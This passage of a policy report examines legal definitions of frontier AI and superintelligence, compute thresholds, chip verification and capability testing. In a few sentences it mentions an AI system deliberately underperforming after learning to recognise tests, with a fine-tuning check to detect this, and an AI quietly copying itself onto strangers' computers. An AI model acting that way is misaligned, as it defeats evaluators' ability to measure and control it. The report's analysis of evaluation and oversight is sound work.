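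Conner also asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This could matter in Europe, where the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. If the framework restricts such access, a developer might be unable to comply with both American and European rules, but only people who have read the framework can tell whether it does.

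Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large developers saw the AI review framework while open-source developers were mostly left out, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published. A large company that knows the rules can plan its release dates around them, while a small developer has to ask officials what applies to it, or guess. Open-source developers have more reason than most to want the rules in advance, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded its parameters.

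### Whether voluntary review amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The law firm Ropes & Gray is more restrained in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calling the order voluntary in form but pointing to the institutions it creates, particularly the NSA benchmark and a government-managed review period.

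On paper, this order differs greatly from a licensing system, in which a company breaks the law if it releases a product without permission. The order does not make it an offence for a developer to decline to take part, or to take part and then release the model even if officials dislike what they find.

The critics' argument depends on what happens to a developer that declines the review. TechTarget noted that it was unclear whether the review would be voluntary in practice for companies that have or are bidding for federal contracts. Such a company could see a risk in declining even if no official threatened it. The action against Anthropic makes the worry more concrete, because it showed that the government could use a separate law to cut off users' access to a model. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how that action might affect companies' compliance with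 the order.

This makes "de facto licensing" a plausible description for the largest developers, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic before the framework existed, so the action was not a punishment for refusing a review. The critics would have better evidence if a developer declined a review and then lost a contract or faced an export order. If a developer released a covered model without review and faced no penalty, that would count against them. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders may not recognise either case.

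The review may also be too weak. The Congressional Research Service points out that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers don't take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the time allowed is too short. Companies that don't depend on federal contracts may easily avoid a review that is burdensome for those that do.

### The case for secrecy

The government has good reasons to keep parts of the test secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to fail them. A serious test of hacking might also use unpatched flaws in real software or the NSA's own methods, and publishing those would help attackers. A foreign government could learn from the threshold how much hacking ability American officials think they can defend against.

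These reasons support classifying the tasks, and perhaps the score, but they are less convincing for the rest. The administration could describe in general terms what kind of ability makes a model covered, how long a typical review takes, how developers can challenge a decision, and what happens to developers that decline. This information would not help a developer cheat or an attacker break into a computer. The order calls for a classified benchmarking process but describes the framework only as voluntary, so keeping the whole framework unpublished goes further than the order requires.

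In *Locked Down*, AI policy commentator Leicht writes that people concerned about security fear what advanced AI could do for the country's enemies, while others find the likely government interventions almost as frightening. He doesn't think the recent moves were malicious, and gives "mad executive scrambles" as part of the explanation. His view is a reasonable caution against assuming a hidden licensing plan behind what may be rushed work, but it doesn't help developers who need to know the rules.

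The Federation of American Scientists proposes using government-funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors to check the benchmark without publishing it. These centres already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict work for other clients, so they wouldn't depend on money from the developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order gives none.

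The proposal would probably catch some technical mistakes in a secret definition. But its assessors would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them. The proposal also wouldn't tell a small developer whether its model is covered, so it would not make the definition much easier to follow.

Keeping the threshold secret is tolerable here mainly because it only triggers a review that developers can refuse. A criminal ban on covered frontier models would be very hard to defend if its threshold were secret, because people would face punishment for exceeding a limit they couldn't know. Developers can at least read the Sanders–Casar bill, although some of its clauses are vague.

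### Renaming AI

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official letters, websites, reports and similar documents. The White House argued that the new term better captures the technology's promise (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

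The order defines Super Intelligence using the existing definition of artificial intelligence in federal law, which Biden's order had also used for AI in general. The definition covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This is far broader than superintelligence in the usual sense, because it describes what systems do but sets no standard for how well they must do it. A program that recommends films can therefore qualify.

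The law firm Wiley confirms in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order changes the terminology but not the law's scope. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording unless somebody amends them. The order also does not affect the covered frontier models of the June order, since they depend on the NSA's threshold, not the general name for the technology.

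The new name could still cause trouble for anyone drafting a ban. The Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw superintelligence under its own, much narrower definition, but a ban on "Super Intelligence" that used the executive branch's definition would cover film recommendations and spam filters. Wiley also warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes.

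Agencies have mostly adopted the change, though unevenly. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page that tracks the order, found that the government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times on 2 October. By 29 October the site was called SI.gov and didn't use "AI" at all. Giella found that the State Department and the Department of Energy were still using both terms in early December.

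### The missing statutory definition

The September order also calls for a new legal definition. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft one. Inside the Suits put the deadline at 28 November.

By 6 December, no one had reported that Kratsios had delivered the draft. Giella's article of that date still gives the existing definition and mentions no replacement. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order requires him to send the proposal to the president but doesn't require anyone to publish it.

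If the definition keeps the present scope, it will still cover film recommendations, and only the name will change. If it covers only systems that surpass people, it will need a way to measure whether they do, which raises the same problems of choosing tasks and human competitors as the Sanders–Casar bill. A narrower definition could also disrupt existing programmes. Wiley expects the proposal to affect laws such as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and the CHIPS and Science Act, along with authorisations for research and for NIST's work on standards. If those laws applied only to superhuman systems, much ordinary AI research might fall outside them.

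Congress would have to pass any new definition, and some of its members have already objected to the name. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models that have reached or are close to "the high bar of super intelligence". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

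## Which definitions survive technical change

A legal definition can become outdated in two ways. It can stop covering dangerous things when people learn to make them by methods it doesn't include. It can also start covering harmless things when something rare becomes ordinary, as the 400-gram limit on explosive projectiles came to cover ammunition that all armed forces used. A compute threshold tends to develop both problems at once, and the first calls for lowering the threshold while the second calls for raising it.

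### How fast the compute for a given ability falls

Researchers measure efficiency gains by finding newer models that match an older model's abilities and comparing the compute used to train each. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this, and also compares the abilities of older and newer models trained with about the same compute. Other studies fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. All these studies lack good data, because developers often don't publish their training compute and few tests stay useful for long.

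In October, Tadepalli (2026) reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that published estimates differ by an order of magnitude. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three between threefold and fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold for modern models.

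*The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in the research institute Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, gives a higher figure. Its best guess is tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest estimate here comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The table applies these rates to an ability that takes 10^25 operations today.

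| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | Operations needed after three years | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.3 × 10^24 | 8 times |
| 3× | Low end of the three estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 3.7 × 10^23 | 27 times |
| 6× | *From AGI to ASI* | 4.6 × 10^22 | 216 times |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^22 | 1,000 times |
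| 60× | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 4.6 × 10^19 | 216,000 times |

The last row is probably too extreme. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objected that the 60-fold figure depends mostly on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A regulator should still care how little compute others need to match a wasteful model. But correcting one company's waste saves compute only once, so it's a poor basis for a rate that continues for three years.

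Even the lower rates would be a problem for the draft superintelligence treaty, which sets a limit of 10^24 operations. Training Llama 3.1 took 38 times that many. If training efficiency tripled each year, a developer could match the model within the limit about three years and four months after Meta trained it. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, the wait would be about 19 months, so a developer could already do it.

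The number of chips needed to train a given model also falls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at a threefold gain, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. If the trend continued, 16 chips would be enough by about 2028, and that is the most the draft treaty would leave unsupervised. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would have to keep lowering a compute threshold, and that the approach would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

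Setting the threshold in dollars makes the problem slightly worse. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 included a threshold of $100 million in training costs. If chips deliver 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, the same money buys 2.2 times as many operations after three years. If training efficiency also triples each year, it buys the equivalent of 59 times as much training.

### Whether small training runs gain as much

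These projections assume that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones, which is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. By Epoch AI's account, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The study suggests that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 may have come from this change of architecture and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which helped large training runs more than small ones.

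The evidence is thin, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the study extrapolated to 10^23. If the finding is right, a compute ceiling might hold up better than the table suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when developers have enough compute to use them, so abilities stagnate once compute stops growing. It also offers another explanation, which is that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Under a ceiling, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

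AI could also speed up the search. Tadepalli models a feedback loop in which AI systems do more and more AI research while the number of chips stays fixed. Progress accelerates without limit in 49 percent of the simulations, and the rate of efficiency gains is the largest source of uncertainty. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't be used to predict what would happen under a strict ceiling. But the results are a reason not to rely on a fixed schedule of reductions in a treaty to keep up with progress.

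### Computation that the count leaves out

A developer can also get better results from a model without adding to its training total, by using more computation for each answer. The model can reason at greater length, or make many attempts and keep the best one. At two operations per parameter for each token, the 200-billion-parameter model from earlier examples uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 500 tokens. If it makes 100 attempts of 50,000 tokens each, it uses 10,000 times as many.

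*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model does extra computation while answering, a stage called inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but neither the European threshold nor the revoked American one attached any duty to inference. The added expense makes this method poorly suited to a free chatbot, but it is less of an obstacle for someone who needs a single plan for an attack.

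Distillation is harder to count. A developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, which avoids repeating most of the large model's training. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance and needed about 3 percent of its training compute.

Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model, trained with 1.08 × 10^26 operations, writes a trillion tokens of examples. This takes about 4 × 10^23 operations. Training a model a tenth of the size on those examples takes another 1.2 × 10^23. Even if the law counts the operations used to write the examples, as the EU's does, the total is about a twentieth of the European threshold. Lawmakers could add the large model's own training to the total, but then every small model distilled from it would exceed the threshold, however weak it was. The small model might match the large one only on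 the tasks in the examples, but it could still be dangerous if one of those tasks is.

Training after the initial run causes a similar problem. OpenAI's GPT-5 beats GPT-4.5 on several tests, including one with PhD-level science questions, although it probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI put more effort into post-training a smaller model. Even counting all the compute from both kinds of training would probably rank GPT-4.5 as the more capable model.

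*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which would ban training runs above a numerical limit. These limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If training became ten times more efficient each year, a run at the lowest limit could achieve three years from now what a run at the highest achieves today. Only one of the four separately bans post-training above a numerical limit.

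### Warships built to the limit

Navies had already responded to a numerical limit by building up to it. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed that no cruiser would exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches. Most cruisers at the time were much smaller, but a navy that built a smaller ship risked losing to one at the limit, so the maximum quickly became the standard size.

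Designers then found ways around the treaty. They fitted large guns and powerful engines within the 10,000-ton limit partly by using thin armour. The treaty measured a ship's weight without fuel, so extra fuel didn't count against the limit. It also counted only ships of more than 10,000 tons as aircraft carriers, and Japan designed the carrier *Ryūjō* to be lighter than that.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed the loophole for small carriers and put cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches in a separate category. Japan responded by building the *Mogami* class with fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches, and later replaced those guns with 8-inch ones. The United States built cruisers with fifteen 6-inch guns.

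The treaties stopped most battleship construction for more than a decade, which saved a great deal of money. But they controlled the quantities they named better than they controlled naval power. A compute ceiling would similarly push developers towards better data, distillation and inference, so efficiency gains would be less likely to stall.

A threshold that triggers duties creates a weaker incentive to stay below it. Epoch AI's list of large models includes six estimated at between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so their developers apparently didn't try to stay below the European threshold. They had little reason to, since its duties didn't apply until August 2025, after they had finished these models.

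### How many models cross a fixed threshold

As budgets grow, more models exceed a threshold, even though efficiency gains let dangerous models stay below it. The AI company Cohere wrote in *The Limits of Thresholds* (July 2024) that existing models were unlikely to meet the European and American thresholds. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, was at about twice the European threshold.

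Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how quickly the numbers would grow. They expected the world's total AI compute to rise about fourfold a year and assumed that developers would use 30 to 40 percent of it to train models for release. They divided that amount among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest typically used about 90 percent of training compute. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

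| Year | Models above 10^25 by year's end | Models above 10^26 by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column stays flat because a relative threshold rises with the largest training run. In the other two columns, the number of models added increases each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar result with a different method, projecting about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

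Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts fell within the ranges it predicted. This is only mild support for the method, because they built the forecast using data from the same years.

Later counts fit the forecast fairly well for 2025. Epoch AI's list has 33 models at or above 10^25, and another 22 that may be. It puts two above 10^26. But the newest entries date from about the middle of 2025, so the list offers little evidence about 2026. Epoch AI's summary of its data, which includes files from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. The median forecast was two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026. Undisclosed runs may account for the difference, or developers may have put more of their compute into other things. If so, the counts could fall short of the forecast while models keep getting more capable.

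A regulator adjusting the European compute threshold has to choose whether to lower or raise it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, the threshold would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^23 floating-point operations in three years to keep covering that ability. To keep pace with the largest training runs, which have grown about fivefold a year, it would have to rise to 1.25 × 10^27 over the same period, more than 3,000 times the lower figure.

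Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to make developers look for abilities nobody has seen before can rise as people learn more about older kinds of model. One meant to keep a known weapon-making ability out of circulation has to fall, and will cover a great many harmless models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that at least 324 models were probably already above 10^23 floating-point operations of training compute.

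### When a capability test stops being useful

A capability test still covers a dangerous model even after such a model becomes cheap to train. But tests saturate, meaning most good models score close to the maximum and the test no longer separates them. The earlier proposal to ban models likely to score above 86 percent on MMLU would have this problem. OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU. A score that only the most capable models once reached can later cover models that companies use for routine tasks such as sorting email.

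Saturation matters less if the test is itself a dangerous task. Suppose a law bans any model that can break into a certain kind of power-station controller in half its attempts. Even if every leading model passes the test, the ban still covers dangerous models as long as the attack works on real power stations. If operators repair the flaw, the ban would cover models that threaten nobody, and testers would need a new target.

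Definitions that depend on ranking models hold up less well. The AI Act refers to the capabilities of "the most advanced" models, and a saturated test can't show which those are. Epoch AI addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one index. In September 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162. But on software engineering, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164, so even with a good index, a lawyer still has to decide which abilities count.

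A result can also go out of date when the software around a model improves. Ansari describes how a modest model becomes a powerful agent when a developer connects it to tools and gives it lasting memory. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model completes each one 80 percent of the time, so it finishes the whole attack in about 11 percent of attempts. If better software raises the success rate for each step to 95 percent, the model finishes the attack in about 60 percent of attempts. It would then exceed a legal limit of 50 percent, even though nobody has retrained it and its developer may not know the software exists.

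A law could require new tests whenever better tools appear. A company can manage this for a model on its own servers, because it can withdraw the model. But if thousands of people have already downloaded the model, a new test result could make them all owners of a banned system.

### Harms that keep their names

Definitions based on harm keep their meaning longer than those based on technical capability. "Permanent blindness" means the same for a laser built in 2026 as it did in 1995, and the laser protocol has never banned dazzlers. Numerical thresholds also last longer when they measure harm. California's SB 53 counts property damage above $1 billion as catastrophic. With inflation of 3 percent a year, that sum will be worth about $740 million at today's prices in ten years, whereas a compute threshold could lose far more of its meaning in one year.

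How people apply the words does change. The rule against superfluous injury could loosen as ordinary weapons became more destructive, and the EU's ban on manipulation could loosen in the same way. If most companion apps in 2030 send messages begging users to stay, an authority may come to see such messages as normal. Or users may have learned to ignore them, in which case the more lenient view would be correct.

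New technology can also cause a harm that no existing clause describes, as the EU found with AI-generated intimate images. An AI system that quietly copied itself onto strangers' computers might be another such case. It could worry security experts for months before it injured anyone or did measurable damage.

A ban on likely harm lets regulators replace an outdated capability test without changing the law. That flexibility leaves developers unsure which test regulators will rely on next year.

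### Ways to keep a definition current

A relative threshold is the simplest way to keep the number of covered models steady. Kumar and Manning describe a rule under which a regulator would look up the largest training run so far every three months and cover any new model within a factor of ten of it. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 operations. If a competitor then used 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and a new model trained with 2 × 10^26 would not be covered, even though it would be just as dangerous as it would have been a month earlier. Kumar and Manning accept that the case for a relative threshold depends on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute size or from its position near the frontier.

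A relative threshold also stops moving if lawmakers use it for a ban. Suppose they forbid any run larger than a tenth of the current record. If everyone obeys, nobody sets a new record, so the limit stays at 5 × 10^25 and becomes outdated like any other fixed number.

The comparison can use ability instead of compute. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. They warn that very few systems would qualify if progress slowed. On Epoch AI's index, if the leading score a year earlier had been 150, all three models above would count. If progress had been slower and that score had been 165, only GPT-6 Astra would count, though the other two would be just as capable. Their definition also leaves out specialised systems that do badly on general tests but have one dangerous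 ability, so they suggest that regulators could set separate thresholds for particular risks.

Lawmakers can let an agency update the definition, as the EU does for its compute threshold. Bommasani and colleagues think the agency should also be able to replace the measure itself, because adjusting the number doesn't help if training compute no longer tracks what matters. Updates work well for thresholds that trigger regulatory duties. They are harder to accept for a criminal ban, because an official could make a lawful model illegal by lowering the limit. A fair ban would need a grace period, but people could keep using the prohibited models until it ended.

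Periodic review leaves the decision with lawmakers or governments. The Washington Naval Treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical and scientific developments. If the compute needed for a given AI ability fell threefold each year, it would fall more than 6,500-fold in eight years, so an AI treaty would need a review at least every year. A review also can't make states agree. After Japan left the naval system, the remaining powers raised the limit for battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, as a clause in their 1936 treaty allowed.

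Combined tests deal with both kinds of ageing, but the result depends on whether a model has to meet one condition or both. A law that covers any model that exceeds 10^25 operations or passes a hacking test would cover a small distilled model that is good at hacking, but also a huge weather model. If the law requires both conditions, it covers neither model. For a trigger, requiring only one condition seems better, particularly if regulators can quickly exempt harmless models, an option that Brundage and colleagues discuss. For a ban, that rule would outlaw the weather model, so compute should decide only which models to test, and the test or the likely harm should decide which ones are illegal.

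## Which definitions can be verified

Even a definition that keeps its meaning for decades is useless if nobody can find out who is violating the ban. Enforcers need the right evidence early enough to act on it. A national regulator can demand records and fine a company that refuses, but international inspectors need the consent of the state they want to inspect.

### Visible injuries and hidden purposes

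The laser protocol prohibits only weapons designed to blind. Doctors can examine a soldier's eyes after an attack and measure the damage, but they can't tell from the injury whether the laser was designed to blind, because a rangefinder can leave the same scar on the retina.

An investigator must therefore infer the purpose from sales brochures, purchase orders, technical choices and training manuals. Norinco's leaflet advertised that its device could injure eyes. The American LCMS could blind people up to a kilometre away, but a description quoted by Doswald-Beck gives its primary objective as detecting and jamming optical equipment. She adds that the open literature on blinding lasers played down their permanent effects even as development continued. A ban that depends on purpose gives manufacturers another reason to keep the purpose out of their documents.

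Nobody inspects states for blinding lasers, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the protocol on these weapons doesn't provide for verification or sanctions and doesn't oblige states to disclose their stocks. The rule against superfluous injury has no inspectors either, and compliance with it would be even harder to verify, because inspectors would need to know how an army plans to use a weapon and what alternatives it has, as well as what wounds the weapon causes.

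States rely on weaker checks instead. The parties to the convention that contains the laser protocol have called on all members to report on their own compliance, and the United Nations gives 31 March as the yearly deadline. UNODA's *CCW Compliance Mechanism* also describes a pool of experts who can help on request. Governments review their own new weapons under Article 36, but *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020) points out that they often do so in secret. States also depend on spies, journalists and campaign groups such as Human Rights Watch.

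These checks may be good enough for blinding lasers. Lamberth and Scharre observe that the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions also lack formal inspections, although states must be open about eliminating their stocks. An army that secretly kept a few hundred blinding lasers would gain little from them and would risk exposure as soon as it used them. People who want to ban superintelligence believe a single violation could be catastrophic. If they are right, checks that eventually catch most violations are far too weak for such a ban.

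### Proving that an AI system caused a harm

Civil regulators have legal powers that weapons inspectors lack, but to enforce a rule against harm they have to show what would have happened without the AI system. If a man used a chatbot while planning an attack, investigators can read his messages if the company kept them. But he may also have used textbooks and search engines, so someone has to judge whether he would have managed without the chatbot. If he ran a downloaded model on his own computer, there may be no messages to read.

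Some harms are easier to detect in a large group than in any one person. Suppose a companion app has 100,000 users and 3 percent of them become severely depressed within a year, compared with 2 percent of otherwise similar people who don't use it. The app seems to be responsible for about 1,000 of the 3,000 cases. But the chance that it caused any one user's depression is only about a third. Civil courts commonly require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so on these figures alone, all 3,000 users could lose their lawsuits.

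Under a ban on likely harm, such as the EU's ban on manipulation, evidence about the whole group can be enough, but the regulator still needs a fair comparison. Lonely people may be more likely to download a companion app, which would raise the rate of depression among users regardless of the app's effect. A randomised experiment could show whether the app contributes to depression, but often only the company can run one, and it has little reason to look for harm.

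Lawmakers can shift some of the burden of proof to the company. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence. A court must also presume a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the link is likely. The directive only governs compensation, but a similar presumption in a ban would make the ban easier to enforce. It would also sometimes outlaw a harmless product because its maker couldn't rebut the presumption.

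### Compute figures that regulators take on trust

Training a large model leaves much more physical evidence than a designer's intentions do, but regulators have not been checking it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that EU and US rules relied on figures self-reported by companies. Neither jurisdiction had an independent technical way to check those figures or detect undisclosed training runs.

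A regulator could begin with cloud companies, which already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, and in cooperative conditions it has done so with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Ansari warns that nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Customers can also split a training run among several providers. The language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train, which its developers could in theory have presented as 58 separate jobs of 10^22. A developer that trains a model on its own chips doesn't appear in cloud records.

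### Finding the chips

The hardest part of verifying a treaty is probably finding chips that a state has not declared. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the remaining 4.5 million probably have traceable owners too, but roughly a million may not. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. When Epoch AI catalogued large data centres, it found the buildings that house about 15 percent of the chips.

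Satellites can observe a country without its permission and identify a large data centre by its cooling equipment. The smaller the site, the more ordinary it looks. The table also shows how long each site, running at 40 percent of full speed, would take to reach the draft superintelligence treaty's limit of 10^24 operations and the European threshold of 10^25.

| H100 chips | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 |
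|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on a building of this size | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 9½ months | 8 years |

One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was tiny, but the result fits what engineers know about cooling. Electricity records don't help much in finding a container-sized data centre either, since millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power.

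So a shipping container of chips could break the treaty's limit in under ten months without looking unusual. The draft treaty requires supervision of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, but inspectors would have to know the container existed. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could not confidently rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although its evidence comes from open sources and intelligence agencies may do better.

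New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore register new chips before anyone hid them. If they did this reliably, the search for hidden clusters could focus mainly on chips made before the treaty began.

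### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who know where a cluster is still have to find out what it is computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timed digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. If inspectors later asked about a period, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. The method could expose secret training in a known data centre, but other measures would be needed to find undeclared chips elsewhere.

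Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to practical use. These six show the range.

| Mechanism | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit data centres and chip factories | Available now | Takes many people and can't be continuous |
| Location check | Trusted servers time a chip's replies, which can't travel faster than light | Near term, in software | Shows where a chip is but not what it is doing |
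| Proof of training | The developer saves copies of the model during training, and inspectors rerun parts of the process | Needs research | No provably secure and efficient version exists |
| On-chip counter | The chip counts its own operations and can stop at a limit | Needs research | Existing counters are for debugging and don't resist tampering |
| Off-switch | The chip stops working unless it regularly receives a signed licence | Needs research | States may refuse to give others this power |
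| Joint approval | Training starts only after several governments sign electronically | Speculative | No prototype exists |

Apart from inspection, the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are among the least mature. Ansari based these ratings on published work, so secret projects may be further along. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If the companies started now, the mechanisms would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If efficiency tripled every year, a given ability would need less than 1/400 of today's compute by mid-2032.

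The hardware might not have to be tamper-proof. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably open and alter a chip, but doing this to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. Ansari suggests it would be enough if tampering left evidence that inspectors could find later, much as nuclear inspectors look for signs that a state has diverted material. This standard seems reasonable for a warning system, but less so for a ban meant to prevent even one forbidden training run.

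### The limits of a capability test

A capability test shows only a lower bound on a model's ability, because better tools or instructions might bring out more. Even under the test conditions, an attacker who keeps trying might succeed with a model that failed every test attempt. If a model fails all 100 attempts at an attack, testers can be 95 percent confident that its success rate under those conditions is below about 3 percent. But a model that succeeds 3 percent of the time has about a 95 percent chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, because 1 − 0.97^100 is about 0.95.

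Testers' access to a model matters as much as their patience. With a copy of its parameters, they can train it on the task, as its developer or someone who stole it could. They can do much less if they can only chat with it. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that developers could still substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of tests that used private information.

Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible, and wanted every finding to lapse when its assumptions stop being true, which can happen within days.

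A model may also perform below its real ability, either because its developer trained it to fail or because it learned to recognise tests. Testers can check for this by giving the model a little more training on the task. If its score jumps after a few examples, it probably had most of the ability already. If the score stays low, that is better evidence that the ability is missing, but not proof. Most of these errors favour the developer, but a test can also overstate a model's ability if it has memorised the answers.

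Rival states would find capability limits especially hard to check. A government would have to hand over its best hacking model to foreign inspectors to show that the model was within the limit, and it could install a better one after they left. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that inspectors can keep accounts of physical items such as missiles, but for intangible technology they usually have to combine risk assessments with spot checks. Under the American order of June 2026, even the benchmark is secret, so outsiders can't reproduce the result.

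Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting something that other states can see. If states feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. They could also agree on how autonomous ships must behave near other vessels. This approach works only where behaviour is visible, so it wouldn't help with AI inside a nuclear command system.

### Why states refuse inspectors

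States limit inspections even though inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. They call this a trade-off between transparency and security.

In their mathematical model, one state may arm secretly while another watches it. In each period the secret effort succeeds with probability λ, and the rival then learns of the new weapons anyway. If the effort doesn't succeed, the rival still detects it with probability τ. The chance that cheating comes to light is therefore:

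λ + τ(1 − λ)

Suppose λ is 5 percent and satellites and spies give a τ of 20 percent. Cheating is then discovered 24 percent of the time. If inspectors raise τ to 90 percent, the figure becomes 90.5 percent. Ignoring how much states discount the future, an agreement can hold if the chance of discovery multiplied by what the cheater would lose is at least as large as the expected gain from arming minus its cost. But more openness may leave the inspected state worse off in a war, so sometimes no level of access reveals enough to the other side while keeping the inspected state safe enough.

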